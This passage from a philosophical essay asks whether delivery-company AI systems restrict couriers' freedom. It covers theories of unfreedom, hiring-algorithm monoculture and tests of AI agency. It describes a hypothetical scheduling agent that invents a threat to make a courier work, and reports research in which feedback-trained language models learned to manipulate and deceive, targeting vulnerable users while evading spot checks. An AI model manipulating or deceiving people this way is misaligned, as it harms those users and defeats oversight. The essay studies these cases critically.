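In Version 2, a learned system suspends couriers for losing signal, a criterion nobody chose or knew about. The suspensions may still have been intended, because the managers meant the software to suspend whoever it flagged. Similarly, a police officer who arrests the wrong man intends to arrest the man in front of him, even though he wouldn't have done so if he had known the facts. Day's forgetful employer, by contrast, didn't mean to lock anyone in.

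In version 3, nobody at the company intended the threat. If the scheduling agent has no intentions, then on the intention view the threat does not reduce the courier's freedom.

### The case for responsibility

Miller defends the responsibility view with six stories about a person shut in a room. The middle column of the table gives his judgments, and the other two columns follow from the definitions of the intention and neutral views.

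| How the person came to be shut in | Intention | Moral responsibility | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone shuts the door in order to confine him | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
| Someone shuts the door without checking whether anyone is inside | Unable | Unfree | Unfree |
| The wind shuts the door, and the man whose job is to check rooms at 7 p.m. is away on a private errand | Unable | Unfree | Unfree |
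| The wind shuts the door, and at 6.30 p.m. a busy passer-by who knows about the 7 p.m. check ignores a call for help | Unable | Unable | Unfree |
| The man who checks rooms looks round, misses him because he is hiding in a cupboard, and shuts the door | Unable | Unable | Unfree |
| The wind shuts the door, nobody has the job of checking and nobody is within earshot | Unable | Unable | Unfree |

Miller argues that we call someone unfree when an obstacle needs justification. In his view, the person responsible for the obstacle is liable to blame if he can't justify what he did, but an unfreedom can be fully justified, so a responsible person isn't necessarily to blame. Miller also sees no clear way to separate acts from omissions, so it matters that the man on the errand had a duty to check. The man who missed the person in the cupboard did everything anyone could reasonably expect of him.

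Kristján Kristjánsson found Miller's link between justification and duty unsatisfactory and proposed a different test. Someone is responsible for not removing an obstacle when it is appropriate to ask him why he didn't. It is appropriate to ask when there is a minimally plausible reason to expect a normal, reasonable person in his place to remove it, even if other reasons easily outweigh that one. This test seems to cover more cases than Miller's. The passer-by could have unlocked the door, and it is fair to ask why he didn't, even if it is a good enough answer that he was busy and someone was coming at seven.

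Hindriks (2016), in *Freedom Under an Indifferent Dictator*, argues for the responsibility view from Berlin's starting point. He agrees with Berlin that intentional restrictions show ill will and so are disrespectful, but he thinks restrictions that come from indifference are disrespectful too. An indifferent dictator might, for example, flood a valley to build a reservoir without giving a thought to the villagers who farm it. He has nothing against them, and he would have built the reservoir even if the valley had been empty. It would be strange if his indifference meant that he had not restricted their freedom. Hindriks also rejects Dowding and van Hees's argument from changing preferences.

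A company can be similarly indifferent. Managers who switch on a lateness model without checking whether it suspends people because of where they live resemble the person who shuts the door without looking. The courier is then unfree on the responsibility view, even if nobody wished him harm. He is also unfree in the variant where the managers asked sensible questions and the supplier hid what its engineers had found, because the supplier is responsible for an obstacle it could have prevented by telling the truth.

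For version 3, much depends on what the company had reason to expect. If its engineers knew that agents of this kind sometimes invent threats when they have a target to meet, the company is responsible for the warning. If they had tested for this and found nothing, it is harder to say who is responsible.

### Wider views

Kramer holds that an obstacle makes a person unfree, rather than merely unable to act, only if people caused it. On this view, a man who fails to notice someone in a cupboard and shuts the door makes that person unfree to leave, although nobody could fault him for it. Miller objects that causal responsibility covers too much. Concerted human effort could remove almost any obstacle, so if failing to remove one counts as causing it, almost every inability would count as unfreedom.

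Amartya Sen and Philippe Van Parijs go further and hold, according to Ian Carter and Hillel Steiner, that a person is free to do whatever he can do and unfree to do whatever he can't. Sen's work on poverty and development is largely about what people can actually do and be. Van Parijs contrasts "real" freedom, which includes having the means to act, with merely formal rights. A courier with an open account but no bicycle has a formal right to make deliveries but lacks the means to make them.

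Brookes, who defends a broad view like theirs, identifies three kinds of argument against it: that it makes freedom too broad a concept, that freedom in politics is a relation between people, and that ordinary language distinguishes being unfree from being unable. The second seems the most serious in the courier's case. If the flood and the manager both make him unfree, we can no longer tell from the word "unfree" whether he has a complaint against anyone.

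A neutral theorist can reply by extending a point Gerald Cohen made against Robert Nozick's view that people restrict freedom only when they violate someone's rights. Cohen said that whether someone is unfree and whether the interference is justified are separate questions. The theorist can easily separate a third question, which is who should do the justifying. The theorist would then say that the courier is unfree to reach the depot whatever blocked the road, and look for somebody who ought to have kept it open.

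### The weather difficulty

Suppose the delivery company introduces a routing program trained to shorten journeys. Over a few weeks, the program stops offering orders in the courier's district. His account is open and the app works, but he gets no orders. The program was never meant to exclude anyone. The company tested it properly, the tests showed nothing unusual, and nobody has noticed the problem yet.

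The responsibility view then leads to an awkward conclusion:

1. An obstacle makes a person unfree only if some agent is morally responsible for it.
2. The routing program can't be morally responsible for anything.
3. No human is morally responsible for the obstacle, because everyone involved took reasonable care.
4. Therefore the courier isn't unfree to work in his district. He is merely unable to, as he would be if snow had closed the roads.

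The intention view reaches the same conclusion, since nobody meant to keep him from working and the program presumably meant nothing.

Some people may accept this conclusion and see the courier as the victim of an accident. But unlike snow, this obstacle was built by a company, which earns money from the program that maintains it. The conclusion also gives companies a perverse incentive to use systems whose effects are hard to foresee, because a restriction that nobody could have foreseen would not count as a restriction of freedom.

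The third step, from nobody being at fault to nobody being responsible, is the most vulnerable. On Miller's account, responsibility requires only that someone can properly be asked for a justification. A company that sets up a system to suspend people can be asked to justify every suspension, and "we tested it carefully" is an attempt at a justification. This is enough to make the company responsible in version 2, even in the variant where everyone was careful. Responsibility is less clear in the case of the routing program. Miller didn't hold the careful man responsible for shutting in someone hidden in a cupboard, and a company that carefully changes its routes seems to be in a similar position.

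But the man's position changes when the person in the cupboard starts shouting. If he hears and walks away, he becomes responsible for the door staying locked, though not for locking it. Similarly, once the courier tells the company that he has stopped getting orders, the company has a reason to look into it and the power to fix it. The weather comparison therefore applies only until someone who could remove the obstacle has reason to know about it. A company can't extend that period by refusing to listen, because it should have to justify giving couriers no way to complain. In the Uber Eats case, reviewers could consider only five prescribed matters, so the platform had limited in advance what it could hear.

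Recognising AI systems as agents would help only in some cases. The responsibility view requires a moral agent, a standard that current software is unlikely to meet. The intention view requires only an intentional agent, and the scheduling agent in version 3 may qualify, because its message was aimed at getting the courier to take a shift. But even if the routing program has goals, they concern journey times, and the courier's loss of work is a side effect. So he would still be in the same position as someone whose road is under snow.

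Dropping the source requirement removes the difficulty, because on the neutral view he is unfree if software keeps him from working. The drawback is that he is also unfree if snow does.

Kramer's view may be a better compromise for software. People made the routing program, switched it on and keep it running, so the obstacle, unlike the snow, has a human cause even if no human is at fault. Miller's worry about overstretching applies mainly to obstacles that people fail to remove, and we can count a program that a company runs without counting those. Some odd cases remain, such as a flood that a dam upstream made slightly worse. On this view, knowing that the courier is unfree doesn't tell us whether anyone should apologise to him. That depends on who knew what, as does the problem of responsibility gaps.

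### Ten employers and one model

The difficulty is harder to avoid when no single organisation controls the obstacle. Suppose the courier gives up on deliveries and applies for warehouse jobs at ten employers, each of which uses software that rejects half of its applicants.

If the ten programs work independently, the probability that all of them reject him is (1/2)^10, or 1/1024. If all ten employers use the same model with the same cut-off and the same information about him, they all reach the same result, so the probability is 1/2. Each employer is equally strict in both cases. But after a first rejection, an applicant facing nine more independent programs would still have a 511 in 512 chance of getting past at least one of them, while with the shared model he would have no chance.

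In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan describe the worry that applicants might be "locked out of the market" because a shared algorithm counts something in their application against them. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's argument that such exclusion is unfair at scale even if the algorithm is highly accurate overall.

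One apparent example is Kyle Behm, whom Cathy O'Neil describes in a book on harmful algorithms. One employer after another rejected him, and he learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seems to have marked him down because of a mental health condition.

The main reply comes from *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Raghavan had also described the worry, with a co-author, in 2021. The paper points out that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people will be left without a job however employers choose. Suppose two employers each hire one of three candidates, taking turns to pick their favourite among those left. If the employers share a ranking, there are six possible rankings, and each candidate comes last in two of them. If each employer has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and each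 candidate misses out in 12. If every ranking is equally likely, each candidate's chance of being left without a job is one third in both cases.

This shows that the 1/1024 calculation can't be about jobs. If passing the screen meant being hired, 1,023 people out of 1,024 would get jobs when ten employers used independent programs, and only 512 would when they shared one. But using different software wouldn't create another 511 jobs. The calculation makes sense if passing means that a recruiter looks at the application. Hedden and Raghavan think that this is often worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. They add that a candidate whom one employer turns down may be next in line at another, because the first employer has already hired the top candidate. That is true when employers hire from the top of a ranking, but it doesn't help someone who falls below a fixed cut-off at the first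 stage.

Their argument also concerns how many people miss out, while the courier wants to know what he can still do. The two arrangements can leave the same number of people unemployed and still differ in whether someone who has failed once has any reason to try again.

#### What happened at one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. The records cover about 3.4 million people and 4.2 million applications between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. A model trained on the play of at least 50 current employees in the role then recommends the applicant or doesn't. On average, it didn't recommend 41.8 per cent of applications. The researchers treat this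 as equivalent to rejection because each position attracted about 2,400 applications on average, more than recruiters can read.

Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected the average share of applicants, about 3 per cent would have got none. Of those who applied for ten, 4 per cent got none, compared with about 1 in 6,000 by the same rough calculation. The second gap is proportionally larger but rests on far fewer people. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, and about 20 of them got no recommendation, compared with roughly 3,600 of those who applied for four. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline that accounts for each position's own rejection rate, and found more people with no recommendations than chance would predict at every number of applications.

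The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one company, but few people applied to two companies that shared one. Most of the overlap must therefore come from something less than a fully shared model. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, had predicted that sharing components would be enough to make outcomes more uniform. At pymetrics, one shared component was the applicant's own results, because twelve of the games were the same for every position and the company reused a person's results for 330 days. During that period, pymetrics came fairly close to a shared system that judges people only on features they can't change, which Hedden and Raghavan call a caricature.

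It is harder to tell how much of the excess the vendor causes. Some applicants are probably weaker than others, and employers would tend to reject the same weak applicants even if each used its own methods. Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment in which Patrick Kline and two co-workers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants who heard from no company matched the share expected if the companies decided independently. But the invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, so differences in quality gave companies little reason to reject the same ones. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how separate employers would treat real applicants, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure applicant quality in the pymetrics data.

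They also had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Each of the 939 applicants with usable results got recommendations from at least 52 models, so the market wasn't completely closed to any of them. But people don't apply for every job in every city. When the researchers simulated applications to a more realistic range of positions, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

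#### Who closed the market

If the ten warehouses in the earlier example share a model that rejects the courier for no good reason, then on any of the three views, each employer may have made him unfree to take the job it refused him. Being shut out of all ten jobs is a further obstacle that no single employer created.

No one intended the courier's exclusion either. Each employer wanted a reliable way to sort applications, and may have had good reason to choose the same product as everyone else. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 model, two firms can each do better with a shared algorithm, whatever the other does, because it is more accurate than their own. Yet when both use it, they can hire worse people on average than if both had kept their own. Hayek would presumably treat the exclusion as he treated poverty in a market, as the unintended sum of many people's choices. Richard Flathman,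 who also requires intention, would add that no identifiable agent is behind it.

The political theorist Raymond Plant replied to Hayek that people can often foresee results they don't intend. This reply has some force against employers who know that their competitors use the same screening product. But an employer sees only its own applicants, so it can't tell whether someone it rejected has been hired elsewhere or rejected by nine other employers too. Even if it knew, it couldn't reverse the other rejections.

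The vendor is better placed to act because it serves all ten employers and can follow the same person across them, as the pymetrics records show. On Kristjánsson's test, it is fair to ask the vendor why it didn't look for people who fail everywhere and try to help them. Creel has proposed adding randomness to each firm's screening, so that an applicant near the cut-off sometimes gets through. According to Hedden and Raghavan, she argues that the people whom a shared system excludes could reasonably object to it if a feasible, cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. If she is right, a vendor that knows of such an alternative and ignores it is responsible for the exclusion.

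But a vendor can have the data and still overlook problems in it. Researchers at pymetrics had analysed the company's recommendations with all positions pooled and found no racial differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under American employment rules. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6 per cent of those with enough data showed a disparity against Black applicants that met the official threshold. A vendor also has to search deliberately for people who are rejected everywhere, because an average acceptance rate won't reveal them.

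Regulators might also be responsible, like the man who should have been checking the rooms, but it is doubtful that anyone currently has that job. American employers with at least 100 staff report workforce figures each year, but these are aggregated and anonymous, so officials can't use them to follow an applicant from one company to the next. Bommasani and colleagues want agencies to monitor how far employers depend on the same algorithms and to seek access to vendors' records.

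If the shared model wrongly rejects the courier, the vendor is the best candidate for the agent that closed the market to him, at least once it has reason to check for the error. If ten vendors had sold ten different models that all happened to penalise the same thing, no single vendor would be a candidate. A strict responsibility theorist would then have to say that he is free to find warehouse work but unable to. Kramer could say that the employers and vendors had together made him unfree, since someone had created each of the ten obstacles. Whether an uncoordinated group of companies could also dominate him is a separate question, because domination concerns the power they hold over him and not just the options they have closed off.

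## Whether an AI system can act intentionally

Nobody at the company meant to threaten the courier, so on the intention view, the threat in version 3 makes him unfree only if the scheduling agent meant to threaten him. Calling the program an agent doesn't settle whether it did, because philosophers usually require more of an agent than software engineers do, though they disagree about how much more. On most of their tests, the rule in version 1 is not an agent, but the results for versions 2 and 3 vary.

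### Beliefs, goals and prediction

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an intentional agent as something that has "beliefs", has "desires" or "goals", and can act on its surroundings to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and walks to the kitchen meets all three conditions.

The program in version 1 stores the courier's rating, which is a very minimal kind of belief, but it encodes no goal.

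The learned system in version 2 has a richer representation, an estimate of how likely each courier is to be late. Its engineers wanted to reduce late deliveries, but the finished model can produce its estimates without containing that goal.

Version 3 comes much closer. The program has the shift schedule, a record of earlier messages, a goal in its instructions, and a tool for contacting couriers. The threat also makes sense given these, because the evening shift is short of people and a courier who fears for his account will probably come in.

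People can dispute whether a schedule and an instruction amount to a belief and a goal, but Daniel Dennett's test avoids the problem by looking only at behaviour. In a passage List quotes, Dennett counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" as an intentional system. Taking the intentional stance means predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. This works for people and complex animals, whereas physics is better for predicting what volcanoes will do.

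The stance adds nothing in version 1, since anyone who has read the rule can predict every suspension. In version 2 it can mislead. A manager who assumed the system was trying to get deliveries done on time would expect it to keep a courier who is always punctual but lives among tower blocks, but the system suspends him. In version 3 the stance is useful for predicting that the program will probably try someone else if the courier refuses the shift, and will probably stop once it has filled the shift. Nobody could easily get those predictions from the model's parameters.

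Dennett thinks that to be an intentional agent is just to be predictable in this way. List treats such predictability only as good evidence that his three conditions hold. The difference matters for language models, because a program might be predictable as an agent for reasons other than meeting those conditions, such as having learned to write the way agents write.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) develops a mathematical test that also relies on interpretation. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of choosing actions in a world one can only partly observe. Roughly, a machine passes the test if someone can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs in such a problem and its behaviour as a solution. The paper points out that even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it influences the world. So a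 scheduling program might count as acting even if it couldn't threaten anyone because nobody had connected it to a messaging tool.

### Agency at a level of abstraction

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) gives three guidelines for being an agent, none of which requires beliefs or goals. The system should be interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (it can change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). The paper applies all three at a "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer has chosen to consider.

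Version 1 is interactive, because a new rating can close an account, but its rule stays as the managers wrote it. The results for version 2 depend on the observer. If the company retrains the model every month, an observer sees its rules change over a year but not over a week. The system looks autonomous to a courier who can't see the signal data, because his account closes with no apparent stimulus, but an engineer who has the data can find an input behind every suspension.

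This result is awkward if the aim is to find out whose act a suspension was, because a company could make its software look more like an agent by telling couriers less about it. Floridi and Sanders aim instead to describe systems as doing good or evil without asking whether the systems have mental states or bear responsibility, an approach they call "mind-less morality". A scheduling agent could easily meet their guidelines without having meant anything by its threat. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) applies the same method to the differences between computers and human moral agents, and considers whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible.

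### Companies as a precedent

Most people already accept that some agents aren't human. Economists explain a firm's prices by its aim of making a profit, and List argues that we should take such explanations literally. He reasons that we can't make sense of how certain organisations behave without treating them as intentional agents, and that if we need to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional justification for thinking it has that property. He suggests that sophisticated AI systems qualify as agents for much the same reasons, and that agency can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware".

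An engineer could object that nobody needs to mention goals to explain software, because its parameters and inputs fully determine what it does. But a physiologist could in principle say something similar about a person. The objection is stronger for version 1, where the lower-level explanation is one line long.

The comparison with companies is also relevant to version 2. List notes that a group can hold an attitude that none of its members shares. Suppose a delivery company suspends a courier only if he is often late, the lateness is his own fault, and he has already been warned. Three managers vote on each condition separately.

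| | Often late? | His fault? | Already warned? | Suspend him? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Manager B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company, by majority on each condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The company suspends the courier although every manager thinks it shouldn't. So the company may have meant to suspend people for losing signal even though nobody who works there did. On this view, the learned system in version 2, like the voting procedure, is part of how the company makes decisions, not an agent itself.

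The scheduling agent in version 3 is harder to treat as mere machinery. As List points out, a group can't act unless some of its members do, and its attitudes depend on theirs. An AI system may run with little or no human participation, and its makers have only a causal influence on its states. He compares them to parents, who help to shape a child but don't normally answer for what he does as an adult. The comparison is rather generous to the company, which has more control than most parents because it can rewrite its scheduler's instructions overnight.

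### Agency by degrees

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, argues that no single yes-or-no test can do justice to such different systems. He describes agency along five dimensions:

- goal-directedness, or seeking out certain states in many different situations and maintaining them when something disturbs them;
- autonomy, or starting to act without someone's prompting, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge;
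- efficacy, or affecting the world without someone else's help;
- planning, or making choices that depend on one another over a long period;
- intentionality, or acting for reasons.

Dung holds that something with no goal-directedness is not an agent, which rules out version 1. A system with some goal-directedness can score high on one dimension and low on another. He judged that ChatGPT lacked autonomy and efficacy, since it started only when someone gave it a prompt and could only produce text. The company in version 3 has increased both without changing the model, by letting its program run on a schedule and send messages. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, also suggests treating agency as having several dimensions instead of looking for a canonical definition.

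Of these dimensions, goal-directedness matters more to the courier than planning, because a one-line threat about tonight's shift takes almost no planning. Dung borrows a distinction from psychology between habitual and goal-directed control. In habitual control, a system repeats actions it has learned work in particular situations. In goal-directed control, it chooses actions by representing their outcomes and how valuable those outcomes are. Psychologists tell these apart in animals by making an outcome worthless and checking whether the animal still works for it. An equivalent check in version 3 would be to tell the scheduler that the company has cancelled the evening shift. If the scheduler threatens the courier anyway, it is probably acting out of something like habit.

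The intentionality dimension is even more demanding. Dung thinks a system would qualify if it had beliefs and could reflect on its reasons as reasons, and revise or endorse them as a result. He leaves open whether less would be enough. Many deliberate human threats probably involve little such reflection, so it may be too much to require before calling the scheduler's message a threat.

### Changing the world and watching for a response

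*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the most precise test, defining an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm would change its price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

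Their simplest example is a mouse that can step left or right on ice. It moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7, so it should go right. If the experimenters reduce the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the same choice succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9, or 0.3, so the mouse should go left. If the mouse has had the chance to learn about the change and switches sides, it is an agent under this definition.

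Two programs might remind couriers to open a delivery app. One is a timer that sends an alert at 6 p.m. The other is a scheduler that tries different times and learns which works best. In the first month, couriers open the app after 30 per cent of alerts sent at 6 p.m. and 20 per cent of those sent at 9 p.m., so both programs send their alerts at 6 p.m. and an observer couldn't tell them apart. Then a factory nearby changes its hours, and the rates become 10 per cent at 6 p.m. and 40 per cent at 9 p.m. After enough evenings, the scheduler moves its alerts to 9 p.m., while the timer still sends its own at 6 p.m.

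A similar experiment can reveal whether the scheduler's goal is to get couriers to open the app or whether that is only a means of getting them to accept orders. We first make the number of accepted orders independent of how many couriers open the app, then change which hour gets the most couriers to open it. If the scheduler still switches to the better hour, its goal is to get couriers to open the app. If it no longer switches, its goal is something that opening the app used to lead to, such as accepted orders.

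If the company stops the scheduler's learning after the first month, however, the scheduler will also keep sending alerts at six forever. Kenton and colleagues accept that a trained policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent by itself, though the policy together with its training process is. They say the same of thermostats. A thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

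For version 1, this points to the managers. The rule can't respond to anything, but the managers would have written a different one if they had thought suspending low-rated couriers would drive customers away.

The result is less obvious in version 2, which adds the training process. Suspending couriers from the tower blocks might leave the company short of riders and make deliveries later. If training rewards only accurate predictions, retraining might still leave the criterion in place, because those couriers would still tend to be late. Training adjusts the system to improve its predictions, whatever effects the suspensions have. So even with its history included, the system isn't aiming to suspend anyone or to get food delivered sooner, though people at the company are.

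In version 3, the program may be able to adapt without further training. Kenton and colleagues remark that it is easy to tell a human in words that an action will have different consequences. The same is true of a language model, whose output changes with its input while its parameters stay fixed. The company's engineers could run the short-staffed Friday several hundred times and add to half the runs a note that couriers who receive account warnings tend to switch off their phones. If the threats are rarer in those runs, they depended on what the program had registered about their effects. The engineers would also need to test an irrelevant note, in case any extra text makes threats less common.

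### Borrowed intentions and imitation

The strictest sceptics would not accept a positive result from this experiment. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that computer behaviour meets four of the five conditions in the traditional account of moral agency but can't meet the fifth. She says that computers have no mental states, and that even if we described them as having some, they would have no "intendings to act", which come from an agent's freedom. She allows that they have intentionality, in the philosopher's sense of being directed at something, but says they get it from the people who design and use them. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, says that a machine may choose its actions but that its designers have determined the beliefs and desires behind the choice. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence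 (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current systems have genuine agency, partly because these systems operate within rigid, pre-programmed objectives.

Johnson's description fits version 1 very well. The rule is about low-rated couriers only because managers made it so. The description fits version 2 less well, because no designer was thinking about lost phone signal.

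In version 3, the aim of keeping deliveries on time comes from the company, but the threat doesn't. A human dispatcher who was given the same instruction and made up the same threat would have intended it, even though the aim was her employer's. So the fact that a system was given its goal can't be enough to show that it doesn't intend the means it finds. Johnson could answer that the dispatcher was free to do otherwise. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, also suggests keeping the word "agent" for systems that things can be "up to". The disagreement is then about freedom rather than the source of the goal, and experiments on the scheduler's behaviour seem unlikely to settle it.

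A narrower objection applies to language models, which learn by predicting text that people have written. Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that AI systems often learn to imitate human data and may learn to manipulate without their designers intending it. The scheduler's threat might just imitate what a harassed manager would plausibly write on a short-staffed Friday. If so, the program does not intend to threaten the courier, just as an actor playing a blackmailer does not intend to blackmail anyone.

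The causal test helps up to a point. Suppose the program learns that the courier ignores threats but responds to bonuses. A program that could only copy bullying managers would still threaten him, while one that was trying to fill the shift would offer money. But a good enough imitator would copy managers who adapt, so it would offer money too. Someone who thinks agency depends on what a system does and how its states interact will probably say that such thorough imitation is more than imitation. Someone who thinks agency depends on experience or free will can say that the imitator still intends nothing. The actor comparison is also weak, because an actor's audience knows it is watching a play, whereas the courier gets a message from the company and gives up his evening in response.

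### Which thing would be the agent

If there is an agent in version 3, it could be the model's weights (its trained parameters), one running instance of the program, the character the model presents, or the whole system, including its instructions and tools.

The weights are a poor candidate for what acts intentionally, because they stay the same from day to day and contain nothing about tonight's shift or this courier's account. They help explain why the program tends to write threats, much as someone's upbringing might explain his temper.

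A running instance works from the schedule and the earlier messages. Suppose the company runs a separate instance for each district. The northern instance threatens the courier to get him to work there on Friday evening, and the southern one offers him a bonus to work in its district during the same hours. Both use the same weights, but it seems more natural to count them as two agents with conflicting goals than as one agent competing with itself.

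However, instances can be very short-lived. *Agency from a causal perspective* lists coherence as a dimension of agency, measured by how similar an agent's goal is from one decision to the next. It notes that an agent that doesn't persist can't coherently pursue a goal. An instance that writes one message and then stops would therefore have very little agency. The character could last longer. The AI manager of the San Francisco shop was called Luna throughout, and a company could keep such a name and manner while replacing the model underneath. But instances can share a manner without sharing a goal. The northern and southern schedulers, for example, could both be polite and still compete for the same courier.

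Dividing the system too finely can hide what it is trying to do. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common design in which one component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, picks the action the critic rates highest. The critic's only goal is to predict accurately, and the actor's is to follow the critic's ratings. An analyst who treated the critic as the sole agent would conclude that the system wasn't trying to influence the reward. But together the two reliably choose actions that bring reward, and a model that treats them as a single agent shows this. Similarly, if the company describes its scheduler as a model that only writes text and a tool that only sends it, neither part seems to threaten anyone. Carro and Lagnado's experiment suggests that such descriptions sway people.

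For the threat on Friday, the best candidate is therefore the running system, with its instructions, records and messaging tool. Other descriptions may also be correct. Kenton and colleagues stress that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the analyst includes, so an analysis of the whole company might treat the scheduler as one component of the company.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

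A delivery app might manipulate couriers even if no part of it qualifies as an agent. For example, it might send the Friday message about the courier's disappointed colleagues without any employee deciding to send it. A program might have selected the message from a long list because couriers who receive it tend to come out to work.

Many accounts define manipulation as hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk objects that manipulation is sometimes overt. The experiments on companion apps fit his objection, since people rated the chatbot's parting hook as manipulative and many stayed anyway. Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Roughly, a manipulator wants to affect someone and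 doesn't care whether the method helps that person see good reasons.

If a program isn't an agent, it can't want anything in the ordinary sense, so Klenk's account needs a substitute for wanting. *Rethinking Manipulation*, which sets out this approach as the "indifference view", uses function. When someone shouts "Hold the door!", the speaker's aim explains the shout, so it isn't accidental. Targeted online advertising can also be non-accidental, even if no one intends the particular influence, because it has the function of affecting people. The app sends the Friday message because it gets couriers to work, so its influence isn't accidental either, and nothing in the selection process checks whether the message is true or gives them a good reason to go. If a fault had sent a random message that happened to make the courier feel guilty, that wouldn't be manipulation.

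Calling a program careless is a little strange, because a careless person fails to take care when she could have. The word fits the company better, since it could have required someone to check that the messages were true but didn't.

In *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, Jessica Pepp and her co-authors also defend an account of manipulation that doesn't require intention, and they acknowledge its difficulties. In one example, another person's influence suddenly fills a man called Daniel with a desire to get drunk and relive the excitement of a former relationship. The influence bypasses his rational decision-making, so an account that ignores intention seems to imply that the other person manipulated him. Pepp and her co-authors think this is wrong, and they hope to revise the account so that it covers manipulative algorithms but not Daniel's case. The indifference view can exclude his case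 if the influence was an accident, because an accident has no function.

Carroll and colleagues break manipulation into four parts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so is a way to increase its reward, which researchers can check with a causal diagram. The incentive also depends on how easily the system can influence them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes their definition of intent, under which a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This is quite close to Dennett's test, and it doesn't require the system to reason like a human. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* uses intent to separate systematic manipulation from influence that arises by chance, and treats covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation, though one that can sometimes backfire.

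The program behind the Friday message has an incentive because it scores better when couriers respond. It need not have intent if it only repeats whatever worked before. The message may be covert, depending on what the courier realises, and it may do harm, depending on how he spends his Fridays. The scheduler in version 3 differs mainly in intent, especially if it first writes a plan to frighten him.

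A recommender system can keep an incentive to influence its users even after its designers try to remove it. Some writers worry that these systems push people towards extreme views because extreme views make their clicks easier to predict. Tom Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, not for actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues, including Everitt, later found a gap in this proposal. If engineers build the user model from records of how people reacted to past recommendations, the model reflects how recommendations change people. If people became easier to sway, the records would change, and so would the predictions and recommendations based on them. The system would then be adapting to how it influences people, which is goal-directed influence under the causal test, even though actual clicks never counted towards its reward.

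### What models learn from approval

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more common when it earns a reward. The reward was feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

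Spot checks could easily miss this. If each user has one conversation, an auditor who reads 20 at random has about a two-thirds chance of seeing none from a vulnerable user (0.98^20 is about 0.67). If the auditor reads 100, the chance is still about 13 per cent.

Nobody told the models to pick out vulnerable people. Their selectivity is some evidence of aim, because a person's vulnerability determines whether manipulation is rewarded. The training process is an agent under the causal test because it adapts to how users react. It is less clear that the finished model is one. It may have learned a habit, such as flattering people who write in a certain way, without representing their approval. As with the cancelled shift, researchers could tell a trained model that nobody is collecting feedback any more and check whether the flattery stops.

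Even if it did stop, the model's goal might not be obvious. *Agency from a causal perspective* gives the example of a language model that adapts its answers to the user's political leanings. Its goal could be to please the user or to get more reward, and either goal would lead to the same answers in ordinary use.

Some later work has involved real people instead of simulated users. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs in the short term during everyday advice conversations. This is evidence that such influence can work on people, but not that a model would develop the incentive by itself.

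### The blackmail experiments

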